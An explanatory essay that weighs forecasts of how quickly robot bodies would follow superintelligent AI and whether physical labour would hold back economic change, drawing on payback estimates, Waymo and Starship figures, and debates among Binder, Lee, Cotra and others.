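# Would robot bodies quickly follow superintelligent AI, and would change have to wait for them?

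## What the question is, and what a robot needs in order to work

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced fastest in work that needs no robot, such as writing, programming and mathematics. Many forecasters expect AI to surpass humans at such work, but they disagree about two claims. The first is that capable robots would soon follow superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. The second is that physical work would limit how much AI can change until such robots exist, because people would still have to do jobs such as pouring concrete and rewiring substations.

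These claims are separate. Someone might think that good robots will take thirty years but that the economy will be unrecognisable in ten, because people following an AI's instructions could do the physical work. Someone else might expect the robots within three years and very little change before then.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defines it roughly as AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set a higher bar, requiring performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Both definitions exclude physical work, because including it would settle the first claim by definition. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a question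 on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "general AI system", which has to pass robotics tests as well as cognitive ones. A date taken from that question already includes part of the wait for robots, so adding a further wait would count that part twice.

Embodiment means that an AI has machines through which it senses and acts on the physical world. It comes in degrees, so an AI that can steer a crane has some, unlike one that can only print text.

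The binding constraint on a result is the input whose shortage currently limits it, so adding more of any other input helps little. Suppose a bakery has ten chefs and one oven. Each chef can fill six trays an hour, and the oven can bake six trays an hour, so one chef keeps the oven busy and the other nine are idle. Making all ten chefs a hundred times faster would not increase output, but a second oven would double it. With ten ovens, all ten chefs would be busy, and the bakery would need more chefs to use any further ovens. On the second claim, AI is like an enormous supply of chefs, and physical work limits the result as the oven does.

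An economy may be less rigid than a bakery. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which output is the square root of cognitive work multiplied by physical work. If cognitive work quadruples while physical work stays fixed, output doubles. In this example, scarce physical work slows growth but doesn't stop it. Much of the argument over the second claim is about whether the real economy is more like this example or the bakery.

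### The parts of a working robot

To take a mug from a crowded shelf, a robot first needs sensors. Cameras find the mug, and some robots add lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or sensors that measure how far each joint has bent. Robots' sense of touch is weaker. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* explains that robot builders got good cameras with little effort of their own because of progress elsewhere, but touch sensing did not benefit in the same way.

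A control program turns those readings into movements many times a second. For decades engineers wrote out every motion of an industrial arm in advance, which worked only where the parts always lay in the same place. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction ("fetch the blue mug") into robot movements. Its training often relies on teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance by a person or an AI. Reuters's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports on a visit to a centre in southern China where trainers wear headsets that show them the robot's view and use handheld controllers that translate their arm movements into the robot's.

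The program's commands go to actuators, the parts that move the joints, which are usually electric motors with gearing. A small motor spins too fast and with too little force to move an arm directly, so a precision gearbox called a reducer connects the two. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and, after friction, multiplies the turning force by nearly 100. A motor that produces half a newton-metre can then hold about ten kilograms at the end of a half-metre forearm. The reducer also adds weight, cost, and another part that can wear out.

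The robot then has to close its hand around the mug. Manipulation means grasping, moving and working objects, and dexterity is skill at it. Fingers need several small actuators in very little space, and electric motors lose much of their advantage when they are made small. The robot also has to grip with the right force, so that it neither drops the mug nor breaks it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point about grip in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Lee adds that dancing is comparatively easy for robots.

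All of this runs on a battery. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that lead-acid batteries able to run a mobile robot for a day made up about a third of its weight. Lithium cells are far lighter, but a heavier battery still needs stronger motors, which drain it sooner.

Robot demonstrations leave out upkeep. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week until one motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. Such a robot could be brilliant and still not be worth buying. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled that customers sent early mobile robots away if they got lost or fell down the stairs after a month without mistakes. Customers wanted about six months between mistakes.

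### Four questions inside the one

Cotra asks Lee whether today's humanoid robots (machines with a roughly human shape) are of so little use because they have bad bodies or because they have bad brains. That divides the first claim in two. The number of bodies adds a third question, and the second claim supplies a fourth:

- Can AI control the body?
- Is the body good enough?
- How fast can factories make bodies?
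- What has to wait for them?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job can also control a robot, because remote jobs taken together already require real-time control and physical prediction. Inference Magazine argues that today's robot bodies would still be unable to do everything people do with their hands, even with the best possible software, and that the need to build and test prototypes would then limit how fast the hardware improved. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, can help distinguish software problems from hardware problems. If a skilled person can do a task through a robot, its body is good enough for that task, and any remaining failure is due to the software. The test gives only a lower bound on what the body can do, because an AI might use it better than a person can.

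Production matters even if both of those go well. A perfect controller running only a few thousand robots would barely affect a large country's statistics. Binder notes that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, which industry already makes in huge numbers. Lee accepts that costs fall fairly predictably once production starts doubling, but puts more weight on whether the robots last and whether anyone can repair them cheaply.

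Cotra suggests a possible halfway stage, AI-directed human labour, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI. Lee grants that a society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but does not think people would put up with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes such labour as the first stage in the rapid growth of physical production, before factories in which robots build robots. If AI-directed labour works well, a good deal can change before robots are ready. It would still fall short of what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour.

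The four answers also affect one another. Binder argues that general-purpose machinery was seldom worth building while nothing could control it cheaply. If so, robot bodies have a modest record partly because they lacked brains, and that record is weak evidence about how fast bodies would improve once the brains existed.

### Moravec's paradox

Arguments about control usually begin with an observation that Moravec and others made in the 1980s. Machines have trouble with things people find easy, such as picking up objects, but do comparatively well at things people find hard, such as chess. Researchers at MIT and Stanford encountered this problem in the early 1970s, when they attached cameras and arms to their computers. According to Moravec, reasoning programs of the time performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks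 and often failed. By 1991, desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but roboticists could have built only an unreliable machine to move the pieces.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain evolved to do both very well. Every healthy person has these skills, so nobody admires them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it rather badly, which made it easier for machines to outperform them.

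Moravec later estimated the size of the deficit. The human retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and a computer needs a few hundred instructions to match each detection. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, he arrived at around 100 trillion instructions a second, about a million times his figure for a 1999 personal computer. He called the extrapolation risky. He expected robots to be able to manipulate most objects by about 2010. A single data-centre chip now exceeds his estimate for the brain, but the humanoids that Reuters watched sorting crates in 2026 were still slow and awkward, so a shortage of computing power cannot have been the only obstacle.

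Bara builds the paradox into a growth model. His example assumes that a physical task needs ten million times as much computation as a cognitive one, and that the world's computing capacity grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines then take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap of about 80 years follows directly from those two assumptions (it is the natural logarithm of ten million divided by the continuous growth rate of 0.2). If capacity doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years. Bara describes the inputs as rough estimates, so the result is a rough estimate at best.

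In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is a real pattern, and writes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (noughts and crosses) or hard for both (picking hit songs), but researchers find neither kind interesting. The tasks left over are easy for one and hard for the other, so they fit the paradox by construction. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Anyone who relies on robotics staying hard could be surprised by a similar advance.

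This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law of nature, but manipulation has still trailed far behind chess and algebra for fifty years. Narayanan also suggests another reason why machines do well at some kinds of reasoning, which is that they can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. A chess program gets this kind of feedback, but a robot learning to pack noodles has to wait for each physical attempt to play out, unless somebody can simulate the noodles convincingly.

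The situation in late 2026 fits either explanation. AI systems have begun to find original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder notes, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Factories run about five million industrial robots (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*), but humanoids, the most talked-about candidates for general work, are mostly for research, display and trials. *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (Wiley Industry News, 2026) reports that only about a tenth are in real-world use, chiefly in small pilot projects. The federation told CNA that institutions and companies bought most of the 2025 machines to help develop AI models (*Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025*, 2026). Current uses often require human teleoperation, according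 to the federation's press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told Chan that most humanoids are still performative rather than functional (*China can build humanoids at scale*, 2026).

### What "quickly" means

People who agree that robots will come "quickly" can still differ by fifteen years. Very different forecasts may also reflect little disagreement, because they count from different events. Binder counts from the arrival of AGI, assumes that no superintelligence follows, and expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Lee estimates 10 to 20 years, but he counts from a working prototype with all the characteristics of a human body until there are 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

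Such forecasts can be compared only if they count from the same event. If superintelligence arrives in year 0 and engineers finish Lee's prototype in year 2, his range puts the robots in years 12 to 22. If they had finished the prototype five years before superintelligence, the same range would give years 5 to 15. Both results assume that superintelligence would not speed up the factories, and Lee based his sense of pace on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which are businesses that people run.

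Calendar dates also obscure how long robots would trail behind AI. Binder remarks that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption are negligible next to that uncertainty. That is true for guessing the year in which robots become common, but those few years could be the entire lag between AI and robots. To answer the question, a forecast has to specify the event that starts the count, how many robots doing what work would end it, and the number of months or years between.

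## The case that capable robots follow within a few years

Binder argues that AGI would bring robots with it, even if nobody invented any further technology and AI never became superintelligent. He reasons that an AI that can do every remote job could also run machines, that industry already knows how to make suitable machines, and that these would earn back their price so quickly that investors would invest heavily in making more.

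### From remote work to physical work

The argument begins with remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning, continual learning, real-time control and physical prediction. Binder concludes that an AI with all these skills could operate machinery if it had actuators.

He points to current systems as early signs. Language models run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, mainly by supplying high-level control (deciding what to do next). Systems trained through teleoperation handle the fine movements and can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

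These examples are encouraging, but they fall far short of covering every physical job, and the first step depends more on how Binder defines AGI. Taken literally, "every remote job" includes flying drones and steering submersibles from a desk, so an AI that proved theorems but couldn't steer a submersible would not yet count as AGI. That makes the first step almost true by definition. It also means that AGI might arrive well after AI that is excellent at mathematics and programming, so part of the wait for robots might be over before Binder starts counting.

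His second step is that "hardware is not the bottleneck". Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, although programming their every motion was very expensive. Machines have long done skilled work when a person controlled them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used submersibles to build underwater structures and robots to perform surgery. Companies paid for this only where a person could not be present, because they had to buy the machine and still pay the operator.

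Robot hands are still much worse than human ones, but Binder says that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. He expects an AI to have the patience to get by with simple grippers too. Robots also don't have to use tools made for hands, because a factory can mount a drill directly on a robotic arm.

This reply works best for factories, whose owners can rearrange the work to suit machines. It is weaker for repairs in an old house, where a robot would have to work around the existing pipes. The comparison with amputees also overstates the case for robots, since many people who use a hook still have one natural hand.

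However, Binder's argument doesn't require robots to do everything. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That assumes the freed workers could learn the remaining task, and if it were repairing high-voltage lines, training them would take years.

### The payback sum

The third step is the financial incentive. Binder thinks that a humanoid should cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make humanoids in the same numbers as cars. Unitree, a Chinese company, charges roughly $13,500 for the child-sized G1, and Tesla reportedly hopes to bring the full-size Optimus down to $20,000. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

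The calculation includes little beyond the purchase price, leaving out the cost of electricity, upkeep and the AI itself. It also assumes that the robot works as fast and as well as a person, never stops for charging or repairs, and has useful work to do day and night.

Benjamin Todd estimates two of the missing costs in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He puts electricity at about three cents an hour. Running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve.

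Suppose Binder's robot works at half a person's speed for sixteen hours a day, and its AI costs $10 an hour. It does $15 worth of work an hour, which leaves about $5 after paying for the AI, or $80 a day. At that rate, it repays its $30,000 cost in just over a year. If repairs cost $10,000 a year, repayment takes about nineteen months, so the owner loses money if the robot wears out after twelve.

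In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot replacing workers paid $50,000 a year would pay for itself in less than six months. They assume the robot can work nearly all the time, so it does the hours of five workers, worth $250,000 a year. From this they subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other wear. That allowance looks low for the early years. At $10 an hour, computing alone would cost nearly $90,000 a year and lengthen the payback to around eight months.

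Even if the price estimate is far off, companies would therefore still want a great many robots, because a machine that repays its cost in one or two years is an excellent investment. But a robot that can't do the job or keeps breaking isn't worth buying at any price. Todd expects the first general-purpose robots to be "janky", which would lower demand, although warehouses could use them anyway. Elsewhere, people may insist that robots perform better than humans, as they do with self-driving cars, and he thinks this could hold demand down for some more years.

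Another argument about incentives is that abundant thinking would make robots more valuable. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd imagines a world where everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision. One more AI chip would then earn less than it cost to make, and robotics would become the most profitable activity in the world because robots could put all that thinking to use.

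### Why robots would start later and multiply more slowly

Even people who expect very fast change usually expect robots to come after AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain why in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They compare an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability grows rapidly once AI does the research that improves AI, with an industrial explosion, in which growth in physical production accelerates once machines can build more machines without human labour.

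They expect the industrial explosion to start later because cognitive tasks are easier to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work. Office workers also produce documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, while recording physical work is expensive. And purely virtual tasks avoid many real-world frictions.

Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why it would also be slower. The first is the current pace of improvement. The computation per dollar from AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they guess that a doubling takes between one and four years, partly because the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year, after earlier forecasting falls of 15 to 20 per cent. The range for robots includes the two-year figure for chips, so this comparison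 is only weak evidence of a slower pace.

The second reason robots might lag behind AI is stronger. A company that finishes training an AI can run millions of copies of it straight away, on chips it already has. If engineers perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would still need years to produce millions. Training an AI takes months, and building a complex factory takes longer.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI-directed human labour comes first, because it needs no advance in robots. In the second phase, robots improve and take over more of the physical work, until fully autonomous factories can make all the machinery they use. The factories do this as a network, with some machines producing parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself. The last phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things within physical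 limits. It comes last because it needs the largest advance. They tentatively expect the number of robots to double in roughly one to a few years at the start of the second phase.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar order of events by looking at what they see as the main barriers to robots, control and cost. Control depends on better algorithms and more computing, so an intelligence explosion would improve it directly. Cost would fall as more robots are built, as it has for solar panels, whose price has dropped by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total ever installed. If humanoids followed the same curve from 100,000 robots built so far, a 100,000-fold increase in production would cut their cost by 97.5 per cent, taking a $100,000 robot to $2,500.

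But reaching that price would take nearly seventeen doublings. After three, with 800,000 robots built, a robot would still cost about $51,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a "relatively gradual" start because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, though AI could design them and manage the builders.

### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

The best-known fast timeline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. One of its two endings, in which the race between the United States and China continues, includes a detailed account of robots.

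In that ending, a fictional American company has superintelligence by December 2027. During 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where governments waive bureaucratic rules and AI acts as central planner. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. Workers who lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and build the factories, while the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence, the zones produce a million robots a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 570,000 robotic arms are currently produced each year.

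Car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War, and they might switch to robots in the same way. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, made a similar comparison in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. By Todd's figures, the world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If factories used half of that capacity to make 80-kilogram robots, they would make roughly 840 million a year. Weight is a crude measure, because a kilogram of robot contains many more motors and joints than a kilogram of car. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, existing industry is large enough to make tens of millions of robots a year.

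The one-year timeline in *AI 2027* is plausible only because of what has already happened in the scenario. The AI is far beyond human ability, and its designs are generations ahead. Each government fears that the other is building terrifying weapons, and officials almost always accept the AI's advice. Companies selling robots in an ordinary market, under ordinary planning rules, would have none of these advantages.

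AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has since moved its dates later. In November 2025 it added a note saying that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. In its *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not delayed it by ten years. The group offers that scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

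These revisions concern when AI arrives. A later superintelligence doesn't by itself mean a longer wait for robots afterwards. The wait might even be shorter, because robotics companies would have had more years to improve their machines. *AI 2040* also mentions in a footnote that governments have negotiated severe limits on robot production, so it evidently still assumes that robots could multiply very fast without such limits.

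### Months or years

The claim that robots would follow quickly has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, superintelligence would make hardware trivial, so good robots would appear in large numbers within weeks or months. In the moderate version, today's kinds of motors, batteries and sensors are nearly good enough, and factories would need a few years to turn them into enough robots to matter.

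The strong version requires AI to find a way around most of the building and testing that new machines normally need. Advanced nanotechnology is one possible way. Davidson and Hadshar allow that robots could multiply faster than they estimate if AI developed it early, but that isn't their main forecast. *AI 2027* comes closest to the strong version, but its build-up still takes a year and depends on human builders. Kokotajlo also told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that once AGI exists in data centres, bodies and infrastructure become the main bottleneck.

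When Binder says that hardware is not the bottleneck, he means that no new kind of hardware is necessary. That is weaker than the strong version, and he still expects a slow start because few autonomous robots exist today and the machine tools for making more are in short supply. Investors would bid up machinery prices and construction wages, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production reaches the tens of millions on a similar schedule.

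The forecasts on the fast side look less alike once their starting and finishing points are next to each other:

| Source | The count starts with | The count ends with | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | A million new robots a month | About 1 year |
| Binder | AGI, with no superintelligence | Robot production in the tens of millions | A few years |
| Forethought | A perfected humanoid robot | Millions of humanoids | Years |
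| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI that matches human researchers | Industry that expands itself | No figure; a gradual start |
| 80,000 Hours, on the slower camp | AI that can do part of the economy's work | Rapid growth in AI, technology and industry together | 5 to 20 years |

The slower camp in the last row doubts that AI can quickly improve its own algorithms, but still expects investment in chips and robots to lead to further investment. Its estimate of 5 to 20 years includes the time when AI itself is improving, so the wait for robots alone would be shorter.

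Most of the careful proponents therefore hold the moderate version, which doesn't require robots to appear overnight. To refute it, a critic would have to show that hands, training data or factories would take decades even with help from AI of this quality. The proponents have mostly shown that a fast build-up is possible. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast episode with Binder, and the person who cross-posted it to an online forum commented that Binder's analyses give very little indication of how likely a fast build-up is.

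A few years would also be too short to replace most physical labour. If each robot did the work of five full-time employees, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, 20 million robots would do the work of 100 million people, but billions of people do physical jobs today.

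## The case that the physical world keeps its own slow pace

Lee thinks a few years is far too short, and allows 10 to 20 years to get from a humanlike prototype to 100 million or more robots. He has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and concludes that machines in the physical world "always take longer than you think they will", even when the technology works. A company still has to raise money, build factories, win approval from regulators and find a cheap way to do repairs.

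### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Around 2020, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship Technologies robots delivered lunch. Each was a box on wheels that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, pay people to maintain them, and operate on thin profit margins. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

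Starship Technologies now has more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, according to its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). Its published running totals imply about 2.5 million deliveries in 2025, nearly double the 1.3 million or so in 2024. But 2.5 million a year is under 7,000 a day, or two or three for each robot. These robots have far less work than the one in Binder's payback example, which earns money around the clock.

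In June 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would close its American campus service, which Lee had visited, and move over 1,200 robots to grocery and hot food delivery in cities. The company says a robot delivers groceries for $3 to $4 less than a courier, and that its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. If those figures are right, robots can take over a large part of grocery delivery in one country. The move also fits Lee's account, because the company is still changing its main market twelve years after its founding.

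Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struggled longer with software. Lee recalls that ten years ago its cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate from that to 99.99 per cent. Getting there meant cutting errors a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long that would take. He now considers the technology basically finished, but still expects Waymo to need years before most taxis are driverless.

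Waymo's recent growth has been fast but uneven. Its weekly paid rides doubled in eleven months, from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to figures collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In November 2026, Waymo still gave the number only as "over half a million". The company had raised $16 billion in February to help it enter more than 20 further cities during the year (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It operated in six American metropolitan areas at the time of the fundraising and had reached 15 cities by the end of October.

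The number of cars has also roughly doubled. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes estimates that add up to about 1,800 cars in August 2025. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 in September 2026.

More cars have not brought a matching increase in useful work. In California, Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3 per cent fewer rides, and nearly half of those miles had no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This may be partly because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. By September, monthly rides were at a record, 50 per cent above a year earlier.

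The cars also still depend on people. By Hubbard's count, remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per hundred rides. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked busy junctions.

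Waymo's numbers help in judging Lee's range. If useful robots started from a fleet of 3,600 and doubled every year, they would reach 100 million in about fifteen years, the middle of his range. Lee's forecast is therefore slow only compared with forecasts from people like Binder. In his forecast, the number of robots grows about as fast as Waymo's fleet did over the past year, and keeps growing at that rate until robots outnumber the cars the world makes in a year.

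### Why cleverer engineers might still have to wait

An Inference Magazine essay argues that greater intelligence might not remove the delay in robotics, because progress there is only partly an intelligence problem. The essay expects very good AI to need fewer rounds of building and testing prototypes, but still some. For example, simulating an artificial skin would be an imperfect substitute for seeing how the material survived a month of intense use. Suppose that each round takes two months and human engineers need thirty rounds, or five years. An AI that needed only six rounds would finish in one year. It could not finish in a week unless it could simulate the wear accurately or get everything right the first time. The essay treats the quality of physics simulations as the crux.

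A comment under the Inference Magazine essay extends the point from one product to the whole economy. It quotes the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, who imagines that superintelligent AI arrives when robots are too few and too crude to replace people at most tasks. People therefore have to do the physical work of researching better robots and building the factories to make them. The new robots then help produce more energy, factories and computers to run the AI, which leads to still better robots. This loop speeds up until it no longer needs people. Dynomight expects a substantial delay before then, because people take years to build factories and power plants.

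This is much the same process as Forethought's industrial explosion, so the two sides agree more than their forecasts suggest. They differ over how long the early rounds take and how much each one speeds up the next. Suppose the loop needs five rounds before it can run without people, and the first takes four years. All five take just under eight years if each round takes half as long as the one before, but more than sixteen if each takes nine-tenths as long. Nobody has measured that ratio, and Dynomight doesn't estimate it. He also concedes that a superintelligence might find an unexpected route to powerful robots, though the gradual path seems more likely to him.

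### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have never put into words, such as how to handle a particular machine on a humid day. To show why it matters, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing one problem.

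Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. She adds that AI might become so good at learning that it could manage without the training. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and then improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profit is so obvious. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and asks whether they would run much faster without people. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is not expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the main obstacle to building them in America is transferring the Taiwanese experts' knowledge. If so, tacit knowledge is already slowing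 the industry, even though the experts are still alive and well paid to help.

Cotra's second reply also depends on how long a trial takes. A wafer of advanced chips typically spends two or three months in a factory, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get a few attempts a year on each production line. It could learn faster from measurements taken during production, as human engineers do.

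But Lee's thought experiment exaggerates the problem for most robot forecasts, because it removes every expert overnight. In Binder's forecast, and even in *AI 2027*, the workers are still there when the AI arrives, and they can answer its questions, wear cameras and correct its mistakes. The thought experiment is a much better guide to whether AI could survive the sudden loss of humanity, which is what Lee and Cotra were discussing.

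### Slow adoption

Factories and households may also be slow to adopt robots that already work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products, and they argue that adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits. In their historical example, factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors, which took decades.

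Brooks similarly distinguishes between the speeds of new research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy. He thinks people often mistakenly assume that all four are the same. A robot video can reach a hundred million people in a day, but its reach doesn't help predict when that many people will have robots.

The electricity example also gives some reason to expect faster change. A company can build a new factory designed for robots instead of converting an old one. If robots made that factory far cheaper to run, it could take customers from its competitors before they had rearranged their own factories. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* rely on this. Hospitals, homes and city streets are harder to rebuild from scratch, so adoption there could take much longer than in manufacturing.

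### How earlier forecasts have done

Sceptics about robots have made predictions with dates attached too. Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for fifty years, published a long list of them on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every New Year since. He also tracks twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives were making in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then.

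His own predictions did much better, although many said only that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such predictions are easier for someone who expects delays to get right, because they fail only if the technology arrives early. He predicted that no laboratory would show a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle to inside a front door before 2025. By January 2026 none had done so, and he no longer expected to see such robots in use this decade. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist, but the share for 2025 was on course to be less than 8 per cent.

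A prediction that gives both an earliest and a latest date is a harder test of a forecaster. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. Large language models met both conditions. He admits he had no idea what the big thing would be.

His clearest miss concerns Waymo. He had predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points. By the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had one in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He hesitates to count it because remote staff help the cars, which he said was believed to happen every few miles. Hubbard reports California data showing one assisted stop about every 200 miles, though those data may not include help given to a moving car. Even with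 remote help, passengers got the service roughly eight years before his earliest date.

Falcon 9, SpaceX's reusable rocket, also surprised Brooks. It flew 46 times in its first eight years and had flown 582 times by January 2026. He calculates a growth rate of 38 per cent a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. At that rate, 3,600 robots would take about 32 years to become 100 million. So Lee's forecast requires the number of robots to grow much faster than Falcon 9 flights did.

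In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a chance of about 0.4 per cent that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones held. They gave 60 per cent to the condition that cheap, capable robots would be invented and mass-produced. Most of their pessimism came from other conditions, especially the cost of running the AI, so even two very sceptical forecasters thought good robots within twenty years were more likely than not if the earlier conditions held.

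It is too early to judge that 60 per cent estimate. But if Lee's range is right, a humanlike prototype would have to appear by 2033 for even his fastest case to meet the 2043 deadline, and he doesn't think engineers are close to building one.

### Whether past delays are a fair guide

Some of these delays would probably have been much shorter with superintelligence. Cotra thinks that self-driving cars were held back more by their software than by their hardware, and Waymo's slow improvement from 99 per cent supports her view. A superintelligent driver might have improved much faster. With enough computing power, it could also have dealt with every dark traffic light in San Francisco at once, but people would still have had to close the car doors.

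Funding would be different too. Starship has raised a little over $280 million in total, and Waymo raised more than fifty times as much in a single round. If thin margins held Starship back, its history is a poor guide to a boom in which investors compete to fund robots that replace expensive workers.

Getting permission is less likely to speed up by itself. Waymo needed approval from California's regulator to expand into Sacramento and San Diego, and received it in August 2026. A better driving system could have produced better safety evidence, but officials would still have had to read it and decide.

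Governments can move very fast when they are frightened. Brooks mentions the V-2, a German missile that entered service in September 1944. Germany fired 3,172 of them in the remaining eight months of the war, over five times as many launches as Falcon 9 made in sixteen years. This somewhat supports the wartime pace of *AI 2027*. But a useful robot has to work for years, not just once like a missile. Germany also built the V-2 with forced labour, and many of the labourers died.

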